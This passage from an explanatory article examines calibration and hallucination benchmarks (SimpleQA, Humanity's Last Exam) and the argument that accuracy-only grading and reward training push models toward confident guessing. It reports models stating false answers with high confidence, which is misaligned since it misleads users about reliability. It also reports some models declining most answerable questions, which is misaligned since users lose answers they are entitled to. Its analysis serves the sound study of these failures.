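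The experiment does not prove that reasoning itself causes the change. Zeng and colleagues' distilled models started from pretrained models, so they had not gone through the general post-training that may have taught the Qwen assistants to decline. Ko and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing the same model family with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, HCX SEED-14B's abstentions on the translated questions fell from 44.9% to 0.6%. Its accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.3%, and its errors from 46.7% to 84.1%. But some of the smaller Qwen 3 models declined slightly more often when they reasoned.

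Later papers tested abstention in other ways. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models pictures and instructions for a robot, some of which the robot could not follow, and found that GPT-5.4 models abstained less when they reasoned for longer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026) used multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, some with no correct option. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 1.1% of them and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 68.6%. When Astra did answer, it was right 54% of the time, against 29% for Sol, but it abstained far too often, including on 63% of the questions that had a correct option. A model's training seems to affect how often it abstains more than whether it reasons does, as OpenAI's comparison of two small reasoning models on SimpleQA also suggests.

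### Accuracy alone, and scores near 100%

Although SimpleQA separates errors from abstentions, many people who quote its results give only the accuracy. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, ranks 44 models on SimpleQA by a single developer-reported score. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp leads with 97.1%, and the average is 37.8%. These scores do not show whether a model with 30% accuracy answered the other 70% of the questions incorrectly or did not attempt them.

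The top score almost certainly comes from a model that could search the web. Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools get nearly everything right on SimpleQA Verified, and they recommend the set only for testing what a model knows without such tools. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also mentions accuracy near 100% for some models on SimpleQA. This is predictable because OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions whose answers at least two people had found online. With search, the test mostly measures whether a model can find and read a page, and there are almost no wrong answers left for testing calibration.

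The latest results no longer measure abstention, even when models answer without search. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes its own runs of the test on its *SimpleQA Verified* page, but reports only the share of correct answers. On 27 August 2026, Epoch began adding an instruction to every question that starts "This is a guessing game, not a test" and says errors carry no penalty. Before that, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Among the models that Epoch tested again, the average abstention rate fell from 15% to under 1%.

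The change makes sense for comparing models' knowledge, because a model that declines 82% of the questions can't score above 18%, even if it could have answered more of them correctly. It also shows that a single instruction can remove nearly all abstentions, so the rate at which a model declines depends partly on the prompt. But a model that follows the instruction answers whether its confidence is 5% or 95%, so unless it also states a percentage, its score doesn't show how confident it was.

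## Humanity's Last Exam: a stated percentage beside each answer

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) requires a model to answer every question and state its confidence from 0% to 100%, unlike SimpleQA, which lets a model decline to answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, when leading models were scoring over 90% on MMLU. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, published the peer-reviewed version in Nature as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

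Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the 2,500 public questions, 41% of which are about mathematics. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short answer that a grader can check against a reference. About 14% of all questions include an image that the model has to understand.

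Humanity's Last Exam prompts each model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score, each under its own label. Phan and colleagues took this way of asking for confidence from SimpleQA. A grader model, OpenAI's o3-mini, extracts the answer and the percentage and decides whether the answer matches the reference, accepting equivalent forms such as a decimal for a fraction.

If a response contains no percentage, the grader records its confidence as 100%. The grader therefore scores a model that writes only "I don't know" as wrong with complete confidence.

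### Root-mean-square calibration error

HLE's calibration measure comes from PixMix, a 2022 computer vision paper by Hendrycks and others. With the same symbols as in the formula for ECE, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is

RMS error = √[ Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ))² ]

ECE averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, while the RMS error averages their squares and then takes the square root. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. With the same bins, the RMS error is never lower than ECE, and the two are equal only if every bin has a gap of the same size. In the example from the first section, 60 answers had a gap of 0.10 and 40 had a gap of 0.05. ECE was 0.08, and the RMS error is √(0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.084.

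The difference is larger when a few answers are very badly calibrated. Suppose a model writes only "I don't know" on 20 of 100 questions and is perfectly calibrated on the other 80. If the 20 refusals fall into their own bin, that bin has a gap of 1, so ECE is 0.20 but the RMS error is √0.20 ≈ 0.45.

### Launch results

HLE reports the error in percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini could not read images, so they took only the text questions.

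| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Used to filter the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | Yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | 87 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | 82 | No |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% | 73 | No |
| o3-mini (high) | 13.4% | 80 | No |

The choice of questions explains part of this. Contributors had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and each text-only question on o1-mini and o1-preview as well. They could submit a short-answer question only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this check, and human reviewers then chose among them.

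This filter was much stricter than SimpleQA's, so it exaggerates overconfidence even more. If GPT-4o had repeated its earlier answers exactly, it would have got every short-answer question wrong. Phan and colleagues attribute the low nonzero scores to randomness in the models' answers, and warn that small gains at this level mean little.

But four of the models in the table were not used in the filtering, and their calibration errors were also between 73 and 87 points. Different models tend to fail on the same questions, so the filter probably affected these four too. Still, all eight models stated high confidence in answers that were nearly always wrong.

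### How accuracy changes the error

If a model states 90% confidence in every answer, all its answers fall into one bin, and its calibration error is the difference between 90% and its accuracy. At 10% accuracy the error is 80 points, at 60% it is 30, and at 90% it is zero. The error falls because the model answers more questions correctly, but its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5 throughout.

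Harder questions have the opposite effect. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new edition of HLE-Rolling, its continually updated version of the exam. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the official leaderboard, the organisers replaced some easy questions with harder ones. If such a change cut the imaginary model's accuracy from 50% to 40%, its error would rise from 40 to 50 points.

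We can use the published figures to estimate roughly how much of the improvement since 2025 is of this kind. GPT-4o had 2.7% accuracy and an error of 89, almost exactly what a model would get by stating 92% every time. The last column below keeps that 92% fixed and changes only the accuracy. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview come from a copy of the leaderboard dated 18 February 2026 in a wiki article, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last two rows are the leaderboard's top two entries in autumn 2026.

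| Model | Accuracy | Published error | Error if it always stated 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 89 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 70 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 46 |
| Leaderboard, second place | 46.5% | 20 | 46 |
| Leaderboard, first place | 54.8% | 39 | 37 |

From GPT-4o to the first-place entry, error fell by 50 points and accuracy rose by 52, so higher accuracy could explain the whole drop in error. The same is true of Google's models, where error fell by 38 points and accuracy rose by 41 from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-5's error is 39 points lower than GPT-4o's, but higher accuracy could explain only about 23 of those points.

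Difficulty cannot explain the results of o3 or the second-place entry. o3 was slightly less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its calibration error was less than half as large. The second- and third-place entries have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51. Comparing models of similar accuracy removes most of the effect of difficulty. The leaderboard ranks models by accuracy alone, although Scale Labs stresses that calibration is important too, and two of its 55 entries list no calibration error.

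As on TriviaQA, mistakes in the answer key will matter more as accuracy rises. In the organisers' final audit, experts disagreed with the reference answer on an estimated 15.4% of the public questions. If the key were wrong on that many, a model that answered every question correctly with 100% confidence would have a calibration error of about 15 points. The rate may be higher in some subjects. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes a later review of a biology, chemistry and health subset, which found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count as disagreement.

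### Lower confidence or better judgement

Scale AI also published the average stated confidence for four OpenAI models: 93% for o1, 96% for o3-mini, 77% for o4-mini and 55% for o3. The gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank from 85 points for o1 to about 35 for o3. Most of that reduction came from lower confidence (38 points) rather than higher accuracy (12 points).

(The published errors for these models are about one to three points smaller than the gaps, which the formula does not allow. The scoring code may leave out a few answers. Dropping 4% of them, for example, would turn an error of 85 into about 83, which is o1's published figure.)

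Lower confidence is an improvement for a model that is usually wrong, but it does not show that the model can tell which of its answers are wrong. A model with o3's accuracy that stated 55% every time would have a calibration error of 35 points, about the same as o3's. Scale AI describes o3's confidence levels as almost evenly spread, so o3 did not give the same percentage every time, but the calibration error alone can't show whether it gave higher percentages to answers that were more likely to be right.

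The improvement didn't carry over to GPT-5 either. GPT-5 was 5 points more accurate than o3, but its calibration error was 16 points higher, which implies an average confidence of roughly 75%.

Recalibration can make confidence percentages nearly right on average without making them much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wizwand's *Confidence Calibration on HLE (test)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists an ECE of 0.656 and an AUROC of 0.614 for stated confidence on this exam, compared with an ECE of 0.031 and an AUROC of 0.644 for a recalibration method called HTC.

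### Two counterexamples

Phan and colleagues called confident wrong answers "indicative of confabulation/hallucination", and Scale Labs' leaderboard still treats the high errors at launch as strong evidence of it. The corresponding passages in the Nature version leave the phrase out. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination, and give two extreme cases:

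| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, states 0% every time | 0% | 0 |
| Always right, states 0% every time | 100% | 100 |

Someone who ranked the two models by calibration error would put the one that is always wrong, which has a perfect score, ahead of the one that is always right and never hallucinates, which has the worst score possible.

The case of the model that is always right is hard to dispute, because a model can be miscalibrated by being too cautious, which is not hallucination. The other case depends on what counts as hallucination. If hallucination means presenting a falsehood as fact, a false answer labelled "0%" hardly qualifies, since the label is effectively a warning not to believe it. Kalai and colleagues count the false answer itself as a hallucination and treat the percentage as an assessment added afterwards.

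Both cases are also easy to recognise when accuracy is published beside calibration error, as it is on HLE. They show that calibration error can't replace a count of false answers, though it may still be useful alongside one.

### Letting users set the threshold

The best argument for a stated percentage is that it lets the user decide how much risk to accept. When a model writes "I don't know", it has already applied a threshold that may not suit the user. With a percentage beside every answer, a user who loses a lot from errors can ignore everything below 90%, while someone looking for ideas can read anything above 20%. A tester can also calculate the score at any penalty L from a single run, by treating answers with a percentage below t = L/(1 + L) as abstentions.

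Kalai and colleagues accept that such percentages can be useful, but argue that in many applications it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer, particularly from users who disregard low-confidence warnings. A program could hide from those users every answer whose percentage is below a chosen threshold.

This works only if the percentages are informative. o1's stated confidence averaged 93%, so at least about 86 of every 100 answers must have had a confidence above 50%. Its accuracy was 8%, so at most 8 of those answers could be right. A user who accepted every answer above 50% would have received at least 78 wrong answers per 100 questions, for a net score no better than −70.

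Even a much lower calibration error does not guarantee that a threshold will help. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 50 right:

- Model A states 70% confidence in every answer.
- Model B states 100% on 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 40% on the other 50, of which 10 are right.

Both models have 50% accuracy, and every gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points, so both have a calibration error of 20. If a user accepts only answers with a stated confidence above 50%, model A gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, for a net score of zero, while model B gives 40 right and 10 wrong, for a net score of +30. Their AUROCs are 0.5 and 0.8, but the leaderboard does not publish AUROC, so the two models would look identical there.

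## The argument that accuracy grading causes confident hallucination

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models still hallucinate, or present plausible false statements as facts, partly because leaderboards such as the one for Humanity's Last Exam rank them by accuracy alone. They argue that pretraining produces a model that makes up facts it had no way to learn, even if its training text contains no errors. Post-training could teach the model to abstain instead, but most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so developers who want high scores have a reason to let the model guess.

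OpenAI released the first version in September 2025 as a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Nature published the revised version in April 2026. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang wrote the preprint while working at OpenAI, with Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology.

The mathematics is nearly the same in the preprint and the Nature version, which mainly adds an experiment on SimpleQA. As a remedy, the preprint proposed putting "explicit confidence targets" in benchmark questions, with deductions for errors. The Nature version calls such questions "open rubric" and usually describes the scoring as credit for abstaining. It also corrects an error in the preprint, which paired a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, although t/(1 − t) gives 3. Some passages appear only in the preprint, such as those on computationally hard problems and on questions unlike anything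 in the training data.

### Producing valid text and recognizing it

In May 2025 the four researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but they cannot work out a birthday they have not seen in training, because birthdays follow no pattern.

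To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare producing valid text with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. They use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | The set of valid texts, including statements such as "I don't know" |
| E | The set of plausible texts that contain an error |
| \|V\|, \|E\| | The number of texts in each set |
| p | The distribution of the training text, which gives errors a probability of zero |
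| p̂ | The pretrained model's own distribution over texts |
| err | The probability that a text produced by the model contains an error |
| err_iiv | The share of mistakes the model makes when used to answer "Is it valid?" |
| T | The texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/\|E\| |
| δ | The difference between the model's total probability for T and the training distribution's, \|p̂(T) − p(T)\| |

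Half of the examples in the "Is it valid?" test come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. The model's verdict depends on the probability it gives each text: above 1/|E| counts as "valid" and anything else as "error". The theorem then states that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Suppose the only plausible texts are statements that one of 100 people was born on one of 365 dates. Then there are 100 true statements (|V| = 100) and 36,400 false ones (|E| = 36,400). The training distribution gives each true statement a probability of 1%. A model that has learned 80 of the birthdays gives the true statements about those 80 people 1% each. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads 1% evenly over all the dates, so every statement about them gets 1/36,500.

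That is just below the cut-off of 1/36,400, so the model's verdict on all these statements is "error". The verdict is wrong for the 20 true ones, which make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.10. Both distributions give the 80 known birthdays a total of 80%, so δ is zero. The theorem gives

err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 100/36,400 − 0 ≈ 0.197.

The model's true error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or about 0.199, so in this case the bound is almost exact.

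The proof treats texts above and below the cut-off separately. Above it, each false text adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, but the model produces that text with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err. Below the cut-off, the misclassified texts are valid ones with low model probability. The model's total probability for everything below the cut-off is within δ of the training distribution's. At most |V| valid texts fall there, each with a probability of no more than 1/|E|, so they account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total and false texts account for the rest.

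### Why an assistant should lose this kind of calibration

Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares the model with the training text at a single cut-off, whereas ECE averages gaps over the whole range of confidence. A model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose we multiply every probability above the cut-off by a factor s, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1. At s = 1, the derivative of the pretraining loss with respect to s is p̂(T) − p(T), whose absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, a slightly different s would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum.

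A model can avoid errors by abstaining, but this makes δ larger. Suppose the valid texts in the birthday example also include "I don't know this person's birthday" for each of the 100 people, and the training text contains none of these abstentions. A model that gives 1% probability to an abstention for each of 20 people, instead of to their true birthdays, makes no errors. Its err_iiv is still 0.10, because it gives those 20 true statements no probability. But T now contains the abstentions, so the model gives T a probability of 100% while the training distribution gives it 80%. This gap makes δ 0.20, so the bound falls below zero and no longer rules out an error-free model.

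This is why the Nature version says that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". It means calibration against a body of text, which is different from whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The abstaining model could state 100% confidence in the 80 birthdays it has learned and 0.3% in a guess at any other, and those percentages would be accurate. The two meanings are nearly the same when the only possible responses are four letters, so OpenAI's preprint could use the plots of GPT-4 on MMLU as evidence that pretrained models are calibrated.

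Adding abstentions to the training text would not solve the problem. If the text contains answers to half of all birthday questions and refusals for the other half, a model that fits it well will decline half the time, but it will still make up a date when it answers a question about an unfamiliar person.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala had published a simpler result in 2024, in *Calibrated language models must hallucinate*. As *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restates it, a calibrated model should generate false statements at least as often as novel facts appear in its training set. The 2025 preprint extended the result to prompts and abstentions.

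The newer theorem applies to arbitrary facts, those that follow no pattern. It uses the singleton rate, the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose birthdays appear 100 times in the data, ten times each for eight celebrities and once each for 20 other people. The singleton rate is 20/100, or 20%, even though 20 of the 28 people appear only once. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model should then hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions, if the questions come up in the same proportions as in training.

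The 20% refers mainly to birthdays that the model has never seen, because it may well have memorized the ones it saw once. Singletons help estimate how much it has not seen. If someone reads the 100 mentions in random order, the last one introduces a new person only if that person appears nowhere else, which has a 20% chance. The next mention from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of introducing someone new. Alan Turing devised this estimate of the "missing mass", and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

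The supplement to the Nature article links this estimate to the validity test. If a birthday is absent from the training data, the model would be the same whatever the true date was, so the date can be treated as if it were picked at random after training. Judging validity on such birthdays can be no better than tossing a coin, so err_iiv is at least about half the missing mass. The factor of 2 in the main theorem then raises the bound on the model's error rate to about the full missing mass. Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly tight, because a calibrated model that memorizes every birthday it sees and picks random dates for the rest has an error rate close to the singleton rate.

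The full statement subtracts some further terms. With N training examples and at least 99% probability,

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question, which is 364 for birthdays. If δ is zero and the singleton rate is 20%, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with one million. With 10,000 examples the theorem guarantees nothing, because the third term alone is 0.90. "At least 20%" is therefore a simplification that holds only for very large collections of facts.

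The theorem also gives only a minimum error rate. Nearly every country's capital appears many times in training data, so the minimum for capitals is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But references to books and articles also tend to appear many times, and models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their other example is counting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds, although the correct answer is one and isn't an arbitrary fact. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out while reasoning, counted correctly.

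### Testing the prediction on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experiments on the 2024 result in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. The journal PNAS published the paper in February 2026. As they state the result, the share of a model's generated statements that are false is at least the "monofact" rate (the share of facts that appear once) minus the model's miscalibration, apart from small terms.

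Miao and Kearns first used bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 statements about films, listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 new statements. By changing how often facts were repeated, they moved the monofact rate from 0% to 100%. The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. At a monofact rate of 100%, the theorem allows a 50% hallucination rate only if miscalibration is at least about 0.5. Miscalibration did grow with the monofact rate, but Miao and Kearns tested the direction of the relationship and did not try to verify the inequality.

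Next they fine-tuned four small language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies. They deliberately made some models miscalibrated by repeating a small part of the training data. In one run with T5-small, the monofact rate was about 28%, and they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions about the biographies stayed about the same. With the GPT-2 models, late repetition made hallucination worse. Repetition at the start of training reduced it, but only by 8–10%.

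This supports the predicted trade-off between calibration to the training text and hallucination, but the models did not learn to abstain. They became overconfident about the repeated facts and produced them more often, and so produced fewer doubtful ones. Miao and Kearns warn that such a model may bring up those facts where they do not belong. The models were also very small by current standards. Kalai and colleagues say that the study "largely corroborates" their theory, but it was not entirely independent of them. The reviewers named in the paper, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, have the same initials and employers as Kalai and Vempala.

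### Why a guess always beats an abstention

Pretrained models would make up birthdays even if nobody graded them on benchmarks. Grading is the argument's explanation for why hallucination persists through post-training, even though post-training includes several methods of reducing it.

Under binary grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and an error or an abstention earns 0. Let q(r) be the probability, given what the model knows, that the grader will accept answer r. The grader accepts at least one of the possible answers, so over all of them

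Σ q(r) ≥ 1.

There are finitely many answers, so at least one has q(r) above 0. Giving that answer earns q(r) points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

A model that guesses dates at random on 3,650 birthday questions will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. Accuracy grading ranks it above a model that abstains every time. Access to a search engine does not change the proof, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

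The proof assumes that abstentions always earn zero, but some tests include questions on which "I don't know" is the correct answer and earns the point. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a question about who probably planted a bomb when the text gives no evidence against anyone.

### Ten benchmarks

To see how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards in mid-2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks, and the other two report on one benchmark each, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Together they use ten benchmarks:

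| Type of task | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice or short-answer questions | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Mathematics problems | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Following instructions, such as a minimum length | IFEval | None |
| Repairing software | SWE-bench | None |
| Replies to real users' requests | WildBench | Partial |

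Even on WildBench, an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a partly made-up answer. Its grader model scores replies from 1 to 10, giving 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations.

The review shows that binary grading was the norm on these leaderboards, but some of the ten benchmarks have little to do with made-up facts. A model that submits a faulty software patch or writes too few words fails the task without necessarily stating anything false, so the argument applies most directly to question-answering benchmarks. The sample is also small, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025.

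Researchers have also built benchmarks for hallucination, but Stanford's 2025 AI Index reported that these "have struggled to gain traction". OpenAI's preprint argues that adding more of them would not be enough. It contrasts hallucination with a chatbot's habit of starting replies with "Certainly", which one test can correct because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. But a model that stops guessing loses points on most other tests, so the preprint proposes that the makers of the main benchmarks change their scoring.

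### Exams that penalize wrong answers

Some exams for people already discourage guessing. The preprint lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the American Mathematics Competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE tests. The College Board removed the deduction for wrong answers from its AP exams in 2011 and from the SAT in 2016.

The old SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, so a blind guess earned 1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0 points on average. In the terms used for models, L was 0.25 and the threshold 20%. A student who could rule out even one option therefore did better to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for language models, which would discourage many answers that the SAT encouraged. They borrow these exams' practice of explaining the scoring in the instructions.

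### Stating the penalty in the question

The preprint explains why the model, too, needs to be given the scoring rule. If testers penalize errors without saying how much, which model is best depends on the penalty they choose, just as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap ranks on SimpleQA when L passes about 0.38. If the question states the penalty, one model can be best at every penalty, provided it adjusts how often it abstains.

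The preprint calls this ability "behavioral calibration". A model has it if it follows the threshold rule at every stated penalty. A tester can check this by comparing correct answers and errors at several thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models. They also added a simple consistency check to reduce hallucination. The model answers the question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know". Each cell below gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

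| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

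The check lowers ordinary accuracy (the first column) for every model. But it also cuts the share of wrong answers (the difference between the first two columns), from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check even though it prevents many errors.

The second column shows that applying a penalty in the scoring is enough to reverse this result. At L = 1, the check raises every model's score even though the question does not mention a penalty. Stating the penalty also changes how the models answer. Without the check, scores at L = 1 were 3 to 20 points per hundred questions higher when the question stated the penalty.

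Kalai and colleagues emphasize that with open rubrics the check helps at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because they changed the procedure there. The question includes an instruction never to abstain, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agree. The small gains in the third column come from having a second attempt and are not evidence about abstention.

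Without the check, all four models had negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. A score is negative when accuracy on the attempted questions is below the threshold, so each model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it attempted when told to answer only if it was more than 75% confident, and on fewer than 90% when the threshold was 90%. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

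### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

Kalai and colleagues also compared two small OpenAI models that differ greatly in how often they abstain. They used an open rubric with no penalty for errors and told the models to make their best guess.

| Model | Rubric | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Closed | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
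| GPT-5-mini | Open, L = 0 | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Open, L = 0 | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Under the closed rubric, o4-mini is more accurate, but its net score is −56.2, compared with −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. When the prompt makes clear that both models should guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so its lower accuracy under the closed rubric came from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge.

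Comparing the two runs also gives an estimate of how often GPT-5-mini would have been right on the questions it declined, which SimpleQA's three grades cannot provide. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini attempted an additional 61.7% of the questions, and its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 points. It was right on only about 9% of the additional questions, compared with 43% of those it had answered without the instruction. The estimate is rough because its answers to the other questions may have changed between runs, but it suggests that GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have answered incorrectly.

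OpenAI's summary of the preprint reports different figures, which come from a separate run in the GPT-5 system card. In that run, GPT-5-mini (which OpenAI calls gpt-5-thinking-mini) got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The ranking is the same in both runs, but GPT-5-mini's abstention rate differs by 11 points, so a single run doesn't precisely measure how often a model abstains.

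### When nobody states a threshold

Kalai and colleagues concede that open rubrics have a drawback, since users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers. Closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use in this respect. A model might follow stated thresholds perfectly and still guess too much when a user simply asks a question. Testers could instead leave the penalty unstated and set it to suit each question, which would show whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. But someone would have to decide how heavily to penalize each error. The Nature version contrasts a made-up meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

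Users may also dislike a model that often declines to answer. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA's questions, and someone who is only looking for a lead might prefer a guess. The same model attempted nearly every question when told to guess, so users could still get guesses from a cautious model by asking for them. It is harder to decide how cautious the default should be. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. But every penalty above zero fits that ranking, from an L of 0.1, which favours answering at 10% confidence, to an L of 9, which requires 90%.

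### From a score to a model's behaviour

The proof about guessing applies to a test-taker who knows the scoring rule and tries to maximize points. A model answering a user's question is not being scored, so accuracy grading can affect its answer only if the developer earlier selected the models and methods with the highest scores or trained the model on rewards that count abstentions as failures.

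Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimize benchmark scores throughout development, but they do not measure how strong this pressure is. In its summary, OpenAI is more cautious than most short versions of the argument, writing that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The SimpleQA experiment shows that a developer would lose accuracy by adopting the consistency check, but not that any developer has rejected such a method for that reason.

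GPT-5-mini is evidence that developers can resist the pressure to build models that guess. OpenAI released it even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, and presented its lower error rate as an improvement. Several Claude models have also declined to answer a large share of SimpleQA's questions. If accuracy rankings decided how models behave, developers would not have released these models.

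The proof also explains guessing better than it explains confidence. On SimpleQA, for example, hedging does not change an answer's grade. Binary grading therefore rewards guessing but does not reward leaving out the hedges. If a model presents its guess as a fact, some other part of its training must be responsible, such as reward models that give confident responses higher scores.

The selection route is hard for outsiders to test because developers rarely publish the models and methods they reject. Researchers can test the training route directly by training copies of the same model with and without a penalty for wrong answers.

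## Training models on scores that penalise wrong answers

Several groups have made this comparison using reinforcement learning. In this training, the model answers each question several times, a program or grader model gives each response a number called the reward, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. For questions with known answers, the reward is usually binary, like the grading on most benchmarks.

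### A reward for an accurate percentage

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to answer every question and to state a confidence q beside each answer. Their reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The part they subtract is the Brier score of that single answer.

Suppose the model's best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 30% confidence, it scores 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 when the answer is right and −0.3² = −0.09 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09. If it states 90% confidence, it scores 0.99 or −0.81, for an average of −0.27. A binary reward would average 0.30 in both cases.

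If p is the chance that the answer is right and q is the probability the model states, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For a given answer, this is highest when q = p, so the model gets the most reward by stating an accurate probability. Because p² grows with p, the model still does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

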